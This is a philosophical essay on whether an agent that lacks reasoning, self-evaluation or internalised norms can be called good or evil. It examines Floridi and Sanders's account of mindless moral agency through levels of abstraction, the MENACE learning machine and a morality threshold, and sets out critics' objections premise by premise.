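# Can an agent that does not reason, judge itself or follow norms be called good or evil?

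## The question and the ideas it rests on

A moral agent, in the usual philosophical sense, is a being that can take right and wrong into account when it acts and that others can hold responsible for its actions. Ordinary adults are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether something without a mind, such as a computer program, could also be a moral agent, and so about whether it could properly be called good or evil.

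A river floods and drowns a man asleep in his house. A woman holds her business partner under water until he stops breathing. Both men drown, yet people who would readily call the woman evil would not call the river evil. If the harm is equal, what explains the difference?

### Natural evil and moral evil

Philosophers have traditionally divided evils by their source. Moral evil comes from what people intend or negligently let happen, and natural evil comes from the rest of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) gives murder and lying as examples of moral evil, and hurricanes and toothaches as examples of natural evil. These examples use "evil" in a broad sense that covers anything bad, even a harmless lie. This sense belongs mostly to theology, because anyone who asks how a perfectly good and all-powerful God could allow suffering has to explain both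 kinds of evil.

Outside theology, people use the word "evil" more sparingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil*, many people, including philosophers, are reluctant to call a hurricane or a disease a source of evil. They usually use the word in a narrow sense, which carries moral condemnation and is reserved for the most despicable acts and characters. Since it makes no sense to condemn a hurricane, the narrow sense doesn't cover it. According to the same entry, the word in this sense fits only moral agents and what they do, so if only human beings are moral agents, only they can do evil.

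On this account, the killer can be called evil and the flooding river can't, because she is a moral agent and it isn't. To decide whether a dog, a toddler or a piece of software could be called evil, we still need to know what makes something a moral agent.

The traditional division also shifts as technology improves. The dispute centres on the views of the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. In an early joint paper, *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), they point out that philosophers usually define natural evil as the evil that human beings do not start and cannot prevent, defuse or control. On that definition, less evil counts as natural as engineering improves. Earlier generations could do little about a flood, but if a town could have built a levee and chose not to, somebody may have to answer for the deaths. Floridi and Sanders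 arrange such cases on a scale. An earthquake is at one end, since nobody starts it or can prevent it, although people may still be responsible for how much damage it does. Further along is a plague that nobody started but that people could have prevented, and at the far end is a mistake that people made and could have avoided.

Nor does a human source always make an evil a moral one. A healthy woman who carries a disease without knowing it may infect a whole village, and Floridi and Sanders class her, in that role, with the forces of nature. Many events mix the two kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the case of a coachman who learns that he is dying of cancer and takes it out on his horse. The tumour has a natural origin; the cruelty, and the pain that the horse feels under the whip, come from his choice. So what matters for moral evil can't be simply that a member of our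 species started the process. It has to be something about how the person was involved: what she intended, what she knew, or what she ought to have taken care to know. (Floridi and Sanders themselves wanted a further category, artificial evil, for the harm that autonomous software does.)

### Outcomes, actions and agents

"Good" and "evil" can describe an outcome, an action or an agent, and people can easily switch between these uses without noticing. Rain that ends a drought is a good outcome. Handing in a lost wallet is a good action. A person who reliably does such things is a good agent.

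The verdicts often differ. A toothache is a bad outcome that is nobody's action. A harmless lie is a wrongful action with no bad outcome, and it shows very little about the agent, since decent people tell such lies. Someone who tries to poison a guest's tea but mistakes the sugar for the arsenic has done something terrible, from a terrible motive, but the guest is unharmed. In the drowning, the partner's death is a bad outcome and the killing is a wrongful action. Calling the killer herself evil is a further judgement, about the agent, and it requires further evidence, perhaps about why she did it and what else she has done or would do.

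Floridi and Sanders apply the word "evil" primarily to actions. An action is evil if it damages, or could damage, whoever it affects. Motives are evil if they lead, or can lead, to evil actions. An agent is evil only derivatively, when most of its motives or actions are evil. Floridi and Sanders admit that "most" is awkward here, since the number of actions an agent might perform is probably infinite. One can judge the agent over a fixed period, or predict that its future actions are more likely to be evil than good, but neither method is very satisfying. They take this difficulty as support for their view that agents are evil only derivatively. They also hold that an action is not evil if nobody and nothing could suffer damage from it.

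An older tradition, by contrast, locates evil in the will. For Immanuel Kant, moral evil lies in what a person chooses to put first. Even a petty act expresses it if the person puts something else ahead of the moral law. The twentieth-century philosopher Karl Jaspers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followed Kant and held that only the will can be evil. On this view, the poisoner with the sugar is a clear case of evil.

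This difference in direction affects whether an agent without a will can be judged. Someone who starts with the damage and works back to its source can judge the source without asking what went on inside it, while someone who starts with the will must ask that first and can go no further if there is no will.

### Moral agents and moral patients

Philosophers have no agreed definition of a moral agent, but Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, finds three features in most of the definitions they offer. A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, is expected to keep to moral standards, and is morally responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. The definition at the head of this section is a shortened version of Brey's list, and "moral agent" has that standard sense from here on, except where someone is said to use it differently.

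A moral agent must first be an agent, which in philosophy means a being that performs actions. Not everything that a body does is an action. In Brey's example, John drinks a glass of milk because he fears that he is dehydrated and believes that the milk will help. Philosophers call his fear and belief intentional states, meaning states of mind that are about something. Drinking the milk is an action because these states explain it. If John blinks because sand has blown into his eye, the explanation is the sand rather than his beliefs, so the blink is mere behaviour. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, gives the example of a tree, which grows leaves but does not perform an act in doing so. A dog does perform acts, so it is an agent, though in Himma's view not a rational one, because only people can deliberate on reasons. Toddlers are agents too,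 but Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that they are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

For Brey, a moral agent is one whose intentions and actions are guided by moral considerations, which requires a capacity for moral deliberation, or reasoning about what is right. Suppose that a man finds a wallet in the street. He considers that he could use the money and that the owner will miss it, concludes that the right thing is to give the wallet to the police, forms the intention to do so, and does it. We also expect people to return wallets, in the sense that we think they should, even though we know that plenty of them won't. A forecaster's expectation of rain, by contrast, is mistaken if the day is sunny. Brey holds that people are responsible because they can act morally and we expect them to, so we praise them when they do and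 blame them when they don't.

A "moral agent" is an agent to whom moral standards apply, whether it acts well or badly. The woman who drowned her partner is as much a moral agent as the man with the wallet.

Philosophers emphasize different features of moral agency, however, and Semler compares several of their definitions. Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as those we expect to meet the demands of morality, and adds that they have duties, are accountable and are open to praise and blame. Gary Watson defines them as those competent to act effectively in moral matters, and adds that they govern themselves and answer to others. Semler objects that an agent may have some of these features without the others, and neither definition makes clear which ones a moral agent must have. A bright twelve-year-old, for instance, may judge moral questions quite well some years before anyone would hold her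 fully accountable.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit in a way that matters morally. Both drowned men were moral patients. A newborn baby is also a moral patient, though not a moral agent, and most people now think the same of many animals. Floridi, in *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014), asks how the class of agents relates to the class of patients. One view, which he finds in Kant and in much Christian ethics, is that the two classes have the same members. Environmental and animal ethicists have since enlarged the class of patients, so that agents are only a part of it. Hardly anyone defends the idea of a moral agent that is not also a patient. Such an agent would have to resemble Aristotle's God, who affects the world but is not affected by it. Floridi complains that philosophers spent decades arguing over who counts as a patient and gave little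 thought to who counts as an agent, apart from extending the term to companies and governments.

### Reasoning, self-evaluation and normativity

Those who object to the idea of mindless moral agents say that such things lack some or all of reasoning, self-evaluation and normativity. Reasoning is weighing considerations for and against an action and acting on the result. Self-evaluation is judging one's own motives or conduct by a standard, with the power to revise them. Standards have normativity when they concern what people ought to do, not merely what they do.

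Strictly speaking, normativity is a feature of standards, and the matching capacity in agents is the ability to take a standard as their own, which they can then follow or break. The man with the wallet may show all three capacities within a minute. He weighs the owner's loss against his own gain (reasoning). He notices that he was hoping to find no name inside, thinks less of himself for it, and puts the hope aside (self-evaluation). He also believes that he ought to return lost property even though no one is around to see him (normativity).

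An external norm is a standard by which others judge a thing, whether or not the thing can understand it. A clock ought to keep time, and one that loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock by the standard of the people who make clocks and rely on them. An internalised norm is a standard that an agent treats as binding on its own conduct. Suppose a judge wants to acquit an old friend's son but convicts him because the law requires it. She is under external norms, since a higher court can overturn her ruling, but she also holds herself to the law. If she had acquitted him, she would have failed by her own standards as well as other people's.

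Kant separated action that merely conforms to duty from action done out of duty, though the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, recalls his example of the prudent merchant, whose self-interest happens to coincide with what duty requires. His customers have nothing to complain of, but he acts from self-interest rather than honesty and might cheat them if cheating began to pay.

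As Misselhorn describes it, the computer ethicist James Moor's ranking of ethical agents addresses similar questions about machines. The lowest level includes anything that has good or bad effects on people, such as a digital watch that reminds its owner of appointments. The highest level is for beings with consciousness, intentionality and free will, and humans are so far the only example. Misselhorn doubts that the watch should count as an agent at all, because the moral quality of its effects depends entirely on how people use it.

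### The dispute

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders defined moral agents as entities that can perform actions for good or evil, and argued that they need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. They called this "mind-less morality". On their view, an agent only has to be a source of good or evil to be a moral agent. Their opponents reply that such a thing is a cause of good or evil but not a moral agent. In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (2026), Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri accept that artificial systems play a moral role but deny that this makes them moral agents. Brey prefers to call artifacts with moral effects "moral factors".

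The wording can make the two sides look closer than they are. Floridi describes moral agents as sources of moral action, while Semler, who wants to keep to a stricter standard, defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action". The two descriptions differ only in the word "genuine", which for Semler means roughly that the entity can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. The dispute is partly about a word, but Brey, who thinks we should judge concepts by their usefulness, gives a reason to care about it. A good concept draws attention to something important without hiding something else important, and people can disagree in substance about what we would overlook if we used one term for both a judge and a program.

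Whether machines are conscious is a different question. Semler and Véliz both tie moral agency to acting on reasons, but they disagree about whether it requires consciousness. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are not moral agents because, without sentience, they cannot respond to reasons or be autonomous. Semler argues that an entity could in principle act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without any inner experience. If Semler is right, a future machine might meet the strict standard without being conscious. Consciousness is not enough for moral agency in any case, since toddlers are conscious but are not moral agents.

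Whether machines have rights is another separate question, about their status as moral patients. A baby, for example, has rights but is not morally responsible for anything. Floridi and Sanders hold that artificial agents can be moral patients as well as moral agents, but someone could accept either claim without the other.

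## Floridi and Sanders's account of moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders start from how an observer describes a thing and leave aside what may be going on inside it. They first set out a method of description, then define an agent, then a moral agent, and finally give a test for calling a moral agent good or evil. They published the argument in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, and Floridi reworked it for his book *The Ethics of Information* (2013).

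### Levels of abstraction

We arrive too late to hear what Anne, Ben and Carole are talking about. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says the engine is not original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says the spare parts are expensive but the market value is stable. They are probably discussing a car, though it could be a motorcycle or even an aeroplane.

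Floridi uses this conversation to explain a level of abstraction, which is the set of features someone chooses to describe a system by. He calls these features observables, and each must have a definite range of possible values. Anne's observables might be security, storage and past owners, and Ben's might be the condition of the engine, bodywork and interior. If a buyer called Delia considers everything on both lists, her level is lower, or more concrete, than Anne's or Ben's. Their levels are higher, or more abstract, because each leaves out things that Delia observes.

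The method of abstraction comes from scientific modelling, where a model's variables stand for observable features and the model leaves out everything else. Some of its vocabulary comes from a branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify how a system behaves. Critics had attacked the use of levels in philosophy, and Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, defended a refined version of it. Floridi thinks arguments about what intelligence or agency is make no progress unless people say which features they are looking at. He admires Alan Turing for fixing a level, a conversation through a computer terminal, and asking whether a machine could pass for a human being at that level, without defining intelligence.

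Floridi denies that people can say whatever they like as long as they name their level of abstraction. We choose a level for a purpose, and some levels serve a given purpose better than others. A mechanic's list, for instance, is a poor guide to a car's price at auction. Anyone who calls a thing an agent must therefore be ready to defend the level at which it is one.

### What makes something an agent

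At a very abstract level, an agent is anything that starts a change in its environment or exerts power over it. Alice, Floridi's example of an ordinary human, is an agent in that sense, but so is an earthquake. Floridi thinks earthquakes "can hardly count as agents", so he adds observables until earthquakes no longer qualify.

Floridi and Sanders treat an agent as a system whose state changes according to what they call transition rules. A kettle, for example, goes from off to on when someone presses the switch. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without responding directly to something outside it. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the transition rules themselves, so that it seems to learn from experience. The kettle is interactive, but it is not autonomous, because it does nothing until someone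 presses the switch. Nor is it adaptable, because it responds to the switch in the same way however often it is used.

Floridi illustrates the criteria with things that an observer watches through a video camera for thirty seconds:

| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A rock |
| No | No | Yes | (none) |
| No | Yes | No | A pendulum |
| No | Yes | Yes | The solar system |
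| Yes | No | No | A postbox or a mill |
| Yes | No | Yes | A thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | A juggernaut (a huge ceremonial vehicle) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alice |

Only Alice is an agent at this level. A pendulum counts as autonomous, so the word means much less here than it does in Kant or in ordinary talk about an independent adult. The answers also depend on how long the observer watches. Over centuries the weather wears down the rock, which then counts as interactive. Some of the classifications are puzzling. The table lists the thermostat as adaptable, but Floridi says elsewhere that a hospital thermostat which takes in data about the patients and controls a heater is neither autonomous nor adaptable. Perhaps he has different levels in mind, but two careful people could still apply the criteria to the same device and disagree.

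### MENACE

Floridi's best example is a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Donald Michie, an early researcher in machine learning, built it from matchboxes and beads and called it MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine). It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to move, counting symmetrical positions as one. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random.

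After the game, the operator returns to the boxes that were used. If MENACE lost, he removes the bead he picked from each box. If it tied, he replaces that bead with two of the same colour, and if it won, with four. Suppose a box holds three red beads and three blue ones, and he picks red. The chance of picking red next time falls from one in two to two in five after a loss, and rises to two in three after a win. After enough games, MENACE can no longer pick a losing move.

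Floridi considers at three levels whether MENACE is an agent. Someone who watches a single game sees that it responds to its opponent and that its moves are not fixed in advance, so it is interactive and autonomous, but one game can't show whether it learns. Someone who watches a long series of games sees the results improve and concludes that the rule behind the moves is changing. At this level MENACE is also adaptable, and therefore an agent. A third observer opens the boxes and reads the instructions. The rule she finds never changes, because the operator always draws a bead from the right box and always adds or removes beads in the same way. Only the number of beads changes, and that is part of the machine's state, so at her level MENACE is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

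Floridi thinks that most of us are in the same position with modern software as the second observer is with MENACE. People who used early programs could read the code, but companies that sell software today rarely let their customers see it. For those customers, he says, the appropriate level is one that leaves the code out. An email filter that learns what its owner regards as junk is an agent at that level. So is a company, which deals with its staff and with other firms, makes internal changes and revises its strategy. He also includes a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten the structure underneath. The paint is an agent if we observe both it and the vibrations over time, but not if we add a model of how it works.

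It seems odd that a filter should be an agent partly because its manufacturer keeps the code secret. If the company published the code, the filter would go on sorting mail as before. Floridi replies that if we denied moral agency to anything whose behaviour we could trace to its design, neuroscience might one day force us to deny it to human beings too. That is a fair warning, but it counts against his own treatment of MENACE. If we understood Alice's brain completely, we would still say that she had learnt things, and that we now knew how. It would be natural to say the same about MENACE's matchboxes, and then adaptability would no longer depend on what the observer can see.

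He could reply that we should leave the code out when our purpose calls for it. But if a patient dies, the hospital's investigators will want to read the code to find out why, and at their level of abstraction the machine is not an agent. The method alone doesn't support one side over the other. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

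The criteria may also be too easy to meet. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles satisfy all three without being agents. Floridi could accept each tentacle as an agent at its own level, just as he accepts both a company and the people who work for it. Wong (2025) objects that many writers, including Floridi, assume without argument that artificial systems can act. This is slightly unfair to Floridi, who does offer criteria. But his criteria concern changes of state, while Brey distinguished John's drink of milk from his blink by the beliefs and fears behind them. Floridi's notion of autonomy partly separates the two, since the blink is a direct response to the sand. A hiccup, however, comes from within, so it would be classed with the drink.

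### From agent to moral agent

The next step is short. Floridi calls an action morally qualifiable when it can cause moral good or evil, and only then. By this criterion, which he labels (O), any agent that can perform such an action is a moral agent, and no other agent is. (In the book he equates evil with an increase in "metaphysical entropy", roughly the ruin or loss of things.)

The word "can" in (O) makes the class of moral agents large. A filter that has never lost an important message is still a moral agent, because it could lose one. So is a toddler who could knock a candle into the curtains, though on the standard view toddlers are not moral agents. Floridi adds that (O) is neutral between judging actions by their consequences and judging them by the agent's intentions. It defines which actions are open to moral assessment, but not how to assess them.

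Himma uses "moral agent" in the standard sense, for an agent whose behavior ought to be guided by moral standards, and he regards this as a fairly uncontroversial account of what the term means. Under (O), nothing has to guide the agent. A filter that deletes a hospital appointment qualifies as a moral agent because of its effect on the patient.

Floridi intends the account to exclude most things, and he says that there is no level at which we could sensibly treat the magnetic strip that holds a kitchen knife as an agent. It is harder to exclude the flooding river, and so to explain how it differs from the woman who drowned her partner. Over many years the river cuts new channels, so that the same rainfall later produces a different flood, and a bank may collapse on a dry day. If paint can adapt to the wall beneath it, somebody could argue that a river adapts to its valley. Floridi would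 presumably reply that nobody has a good reason to describe a river in this way. But then the three criteria are not enough to exclude the river without the reason for choosing the level.

Floridi's main argument for including machines is a version of Turing's test. He asks us to imagine watching a hospital through a security camera that shows how interactive, autonomous and adaptable everything is. Two of the things we see, H and W, record facts about a patient's health. They use old and new information to decide when to change the temperature of the room, and they revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. Suppose that H kills a patient and W cures another. Both responded to the situation, could have acted differently and could change their general methods, so Floridi concludes that both are moral agents. One is a human being and the other is an artificial agent,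 and he asks whether we can tell which is which. If we can't, he says, we must agree that some artificial agents are moral agents.

But two things may look the same on camera only because the camera doesn't capture the difference between them. Suppose a café's camera shows two men each taking an umbrella from the stand and leaving. One took his own umbrella and the other stole one. We can't tell from the footage which man is the thief, but we don't conclude that both are.

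Floridi expects this kind of objection. He says his opponents argue that the level must leave out something crucial, because otherwise artificial agents would be moral agents, which is unacceptable. He answers that they have to show why it is unacceptable. But Floridi rejected his own first level because it made earthquakes agents, and he relied on our agreement that they could hardly be agents instead of arguing for it. Someone who rejects his second level because it makes email filters moral agents is reasoning in the same way. Fewer people agree about the filter, however, so the opponents do need to explain what is missing.

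### Goals, intentional states and freedom

Floridi considers four things a program might lack that could keep it from being a moral agent: goals, intentional states, freedom and responsibility. He thinks only the objection about responsibility has real force. He grants that it would be ridiculous to blame a program, but denies that an agent has to be open to blame to be a moral agent.

Floridi leaves goal-directed behaviour off the list of observables for two reasons. First, including it would not help us tell which of H and W is the human being, since artificial agents can also pursue goals and even revise them. Second, he wants to discuss harm that arises from the combined activity of many people and machines, in organisations for example, where it may be hard to find anyone who aimed at it. Floridi (2013) devotes a separate paper to such cases and argues there against modelling agency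 too closely on human beings.

*AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* argues that current systems lack true goal-directed behaviour because they work within objectives set in advance. That claim applies only to current systems, so it doesn't show that goals separate people from machines in principle. Floridi's reply therefore seems right on this point, but goals are only part of agency. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats goal-directedness as one of several dimensions along which agents differ, and lists acting for reasons as another. A chess program can aim at checkmate effectively without having any reason to want it.

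According to the objection from intentional states, having goals isn't enough for moral agency. An agent must also mean something by what it does, want to do it, and know that it is doing it. Floridi replies that moral agency doesn't depend on these states. He doesn't claim that machines have them, and in later work he stresses that they don't. He returned to the theme in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), and *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, describes AI systems as acting effectively without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

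Floridi and Sanders reject the objection that a moral agent must have intentional states, partly because we can't look into other minds. They argue that the objection presupposes either a God's-eye view of the agent or privileged inner access, and that in practice nobody can guarantee we have either. We should therefore go by what we can observe. But people often ascribe intentions on observable evidence. If a man bought arsenic, raised his guest's life insurance and then made the guest's tea himself, a jury could infer that he meant to poison the guest. The jury might be wrong, but it wouldn't be merely speculating. A thirty-second recording of him making the tea would miss the other evidence, but the remedy is to watch for longer or search his desk.

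Floridi also appeals to consequentialists, who judge actions by their effects. He says a consequentialist would still regard human beings as moral agents if we described them as zombies without feelings, knowledge or intentions, because they would still increase or reduce well-being. But storms also reduce well-being on a large scale, and a consequentialist who cares about that needn't call a storm a moral agent. She would care about what the zombies did too, but consequentialism doesn't oblige her to call everything that has good or bad effects a moral agent.

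His most important reply divides moral assessment into two stages. We first ask whether the agent is a source of good or evil, which he calls playing the moral game. Whether it means to play, or knows that it is playing, matters only at the second stage, when we ask whether it is morally responsible. This order has some merit. When patients start dying on a ward, the staff need to find the source of the deaths, whether a nurse, a pump or a bad batch of medicine, before they can ask about anybody's motives.

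We often can't say what someone did until we know what she intended. Suppose the camera shows H switching off a ventilator, and H turns out to be the human being. She may be carrying out the patient's wish to stop treatment, murdering him, or reaching for the light switch. The movement and the death are the same in each case. Floridi can say that the death is enough under (O), since each of these actions can cause good or evil. But then the first stage identifies the source of an event, and we still don't know which action we are assessing.

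On freedom, Floridi wants to avoid the dispute about whether everything that happens is determined by what came before. He says that artificial agents are already free in the sense that they are non-deterministic, meaning that the same state can lead to more than one next state. They also pass what he calls the usual practical test, since they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. In his view, they could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptable.

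The first half of this reply fails because randomness doesn't make an agent free. MENACE's next move is not settled in advance, since the operator draws a bead at random, but MENACE is no more free than a roulette wheel. The second half depends on what "chosen" means. Many philosophers accept that a person acts freely if she would have acted differently had she chosen to, but they mean a choice that reflects what she wants and believes. If MENACE chooses a corner only in the sense that the operator draws a certain bead, then it could have chosen differently only in the sense that the operator might have drawn another. For a stronger kind of choice, Floridi would have to bring back the intentional states he has just set aside.

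### The morality threshold

A moral agent may be good or evil. Floridi distinguishes the two with what he calls a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns a single value. People use their ethical judgement to agree in advance on a limit for this value, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good when *f*(*o*(*t*)) ≤ *c* at every time *t*, where *f* is the function, *o*(*t*) stands for the observables at time *t*, and *c* is the tolerance. Floridi thinks we can in principle state the function as a formula for artificial agents.

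For an advanced hospital thermostat, the function might measure the difference between patients' actual well-being and the well-being they should have. For an email filter, it might be the percentage of messages put in the wrong place. Floridi even proposes a threshold for MENACE, a limit on the number of games it may take to become unbeatable at noughts and crosses. An ethical program stays within that limit. If a company uses a similar program as the opponent in a computer game and it still loses after a reasonable period of learning, he says, it behaves unethically, because customers will win too easily and the game may fail in the market. Few people would ordinarily call a program unethical for that reason.

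The two main statements of the test differ on when an agent is evil. According to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if "some action violates it". In the 2013 book, Floridi writes that an agent is evil "insofar as its actions violate it".

In an invented example, a hospital's infusion pump monitors a patient through a sensor, learns from earlier responses how much of a drug to give, and adjusts its schedule between readings. The nurses can't see its code, so at their level it meets the three criteria. The pump gives 9,999 correct doses, all within the limit of 5 mg a dose, and then, after a sensor fault, gives one of 9 mg.

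On the 2004 wording, the pump is evil because one of its actions broke the limit, just as a pump that gives 9 mg every time is evil. The 2013 wording is milder but ambiguous. "Insofar as" may refer to degree, which would make the pump evil to the extent of one dose in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent, or it may mean that the pump is evil only in respect of that dose. On either reading, we needn't call the pump as a whole evil. We can't call it good either, because the formal definition in the book still requires that the value never exceed the tolerance. Under the rule that Floridi and Sanders gave in 2001, an agent is evil when most of its actions are, so the pump isn't evil.

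Floridi could avoid the harsh verdict by changing the function, as he does for the email filter. Because the filter is always learning, he thinks it more realistic to allow a fixed percentage of errors than to condemn it for a single one. If the hospital tolerates an error rate of 0.1 per cent and the overdose is the last of the 10,000 doses, the rate never rises above 0.01 per cent and the pump is good. But if the overdose is the 500th dose, the rate at that moment is 0.2 per cent, and the pump breaks the threshold even though its final record is the same. A learning period like the one he allows MENACE would solve this problem, but somebody would have to decide how long it should last and how many patients could be harmed during it.

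In all of these versions, the reason for the overdose makes no difference. Suppose a nurse who has given 9,999 correct doses then gives 9 mg because the manufacturer misprinted the label. Another nurse with an equally good record gives 9 mg because she wants the patient dead. If the dose is the only observable, the threshold function returns the same value for both nurses as for the pump, and all three are evil under the 2004 wording.

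Floridi could resist this objection by including evidence of what each nurse knew and wanted, since he says that thresholds for human beings are generally only partly numerical and usually rest on some kind of consensus. The verdicts on the nurses would then differ, as they should. But their intentions would then help decide whether they were good or evil, and he had said that intentions matter only at the second stage, when we ask about responsibility.

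## The objection, premise by premise

On the 2004 wording of the morality threshold, an infusion pump that gives a single overdose after a sensor fault is evil, and so is a nurse who gives the same overdose because she wants her patient dead. Philosophers who reject mindless morality think that only the nurse could be evil. They give different reasons, but most of these fit into a short argument:

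1. To call an agent morally good or evil is to appraise the agent, not only to report its effects.
2. Such an appraisal applies a norm to the agent as something that the agent could follow or flout.
3. Only an agent that can reason about norms, and judge its own conduct by them, can follow or flout them.
4. An agent can meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria without either capacity.
5. So meeting those criteria is not enough to make an agent morally good or evil.

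This is a reconstruction. None of the critics sets out the objection in exactly these steps, and some of them want a stronger conclusion.

Premise 1 concerns the difference between judging an outcome and judging an agent. "The patient died of an overdose" may be equally true in the nurse's case and the pump's, but when we call the nurse evil, we are judging her and not the outcome.

According to premise 2, anyone who calls an agent evil assumes that the agent could have kept to a moral standard or defied it. Calling someone rude involves a similar assumption. Suppose a woman says good morning to a man in a lift and he doesn't answer. She assumes that he could have answered and didn't bother, so she thinks he is rude until she learns that he is deaf.

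According to premise 3, an agent needs reasoning and self-evaluation to defy a norm or take care to respect it. The murderous nurse knows that nobody should give this patient more than 5 mg, sees that the rule applies to the syringe in her hand, and gives 9 mg anyway. A nurse who trusts a misprinted label also exceeds the limit. She isn't defying it, but she is capable of doing so, and when she discovers the mistake she can ask herself whether she should have checked. The pump exceeds the limit too, but nothing it does could count as defying the limit or taking care to respect it.

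One example is enough to establish premise 4. The pump counts as a moral agent under criterion (O), but it neither weighs considerations nor judges its own conduct. The conclusion follows if we also accept that it is a mistake to appraise an agent by a norm it could neither follow nor flout, as it was a mistake to call the deaf man rude.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument does not make the pump's overdose any less bad. An outcome such as a flood can be evil, in the broad sense, without an evil agent. A hospital that wants fewer deaths has good reason to withdraw the pump, whether or not it calls the pump evil.

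The argument doesn't rule out good or evil machines either. According to premise 4, an agent can meet the criteria without the two capacities, which is compatible with some machines having both. The argument would not apply to a pump that could reason about norms and judge its own conduct. It also wouldn't show that such a pump was good or evil, since an agent may need more than these two capacities to be either. Semler thinks a machine could act for moral reasons without being conscious, and Himma thinks moral agency requires consciousness, but both could accept all five steps.

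### What the critics require

In *Computer systems* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson begins with five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action, which she takes from contemporary theories of action. The agent must have an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and what she calls "an intending to act". It must do something outwardly, and the internal state must cause what it does. The behaviour must affect the world, and the effect must fall on a being that can be harmed or helped.

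She grants that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. When the pump gives an overdose, a change inside it moves the plunger, the drug enters the bloodstream and the patient suffers. But she thinks computers don't have mental states, so we can explain their behavior by causes but not by reasons.

Johnson thinks that a computer would still lack an intending to act even if we agreed to call its internal states mental. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires. Both think that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop and see a gun at hand. John shoots her, but Jack doesn't. Johnson explains the difference by saying that John freely formed an intention to act and Jack did not, and she admits that this kind of freedom is somewhat mysterious.

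She concludes that computer systems "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. Her argument doesn't support the "never". She takes human beings to be non-deterministic, and says we have no way of knowing whether non-deterministic computers are or will be like them in the way that matters morally. If we can't know that, we can't know that no machine will ever be free. The reconstructed argument is safer because it makes no claim about all future machines, although the phrase "could follow or flout" may raise the question of freedom again.

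Johnson denies that machines are morally neutral. She describes a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. The designers and soldiers never meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why there is a mine in the field and why it explodes when someone steps on it. No one's intentions explain a river in this way. She therefore calls computers moral entities, though not moral agents, and asks us to evaluate the designer, the artifact and the user together. Brey's "moral factors" serve a similar purpose. Johnson doesn't think learning changes the situation. If a program learns better ways to plant worms in vulnerable computers, its designer and user may no longer know exactly what it does, but she thinks this shows only that they took a risk.

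Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also accuse Floridi of blurring action and behaviour, but their own requirement is closer to premise 3. They hold that a moral agent must be able to understand and assess what it does in terms of good, duty, justice and responsibility. Hiring software may make decisions that matter a great deal to applicants, but that doesn't show it understands justice. They add that such understanding requires mental states.

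Himma divides this understanding into four abilities. A moral agent must have concepts such as wrong and permissible, and must grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to deserve it. It must also recognise which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. A man who knows that murder is wrong, but can't see that this is relevant to firing a loaded gun at somebody's head, lacks the third ability. A pump with a built-in limit of 5 mg has none of the four, even if it never exceeds the limit.

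Himma also requires free choice. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next. Himma thinks that both free choice and moral knowledge presuppose consciousness, partly because it makes little sense to praise or censure something that can't feel pride or shame. Premise 3 doesn't depend on this claim about consciousness.

None of Himma's four abilities is explicitly the ability to judge oneself. A referee can apply the rules to other people all afternoon without ever asking whether she is being fair. The part of premise 3 about self-evaluation has more direct support in *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026), a paper on metaethics, the study of what morality is. Lu asks when an AI system would have its own ethics rather than principles its designers imposed on it.

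Lu proposes three capacities. Moral reasoning includes both working out which principles one should follow and applying them. Moral intentionality is intending to do what is right by those principles. Moral reflection is examining the principles and revising them when they prove inconsistent. Without moral reasoning, Lu writes, an agent's moral behaviour is "simply rule execution or pattern matching". Lu also holds that without reflection the behaviour is not the agent's own, because owning it requires being able to attribute it to oneself and revise it. Military drones may get better in simulated training at not killing medics, but Lu thinks this shows only that they have learnt to earn more reward points.

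Lu compares two game-playing programs to show when a machine might meet the standard. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and observers attributed its success to brute-force search and rules supplied by people. AlphaGo and its successors learnt the board game Go, and later trained by playing against themselves. They found strategies that professional players went on to study, and many people credited AlphaGo with insight into the game. Lu thinks that an AI's moral behaviour could likewise become so novel and instructive that we could best explain it by crediting the AI with capacities of its own.

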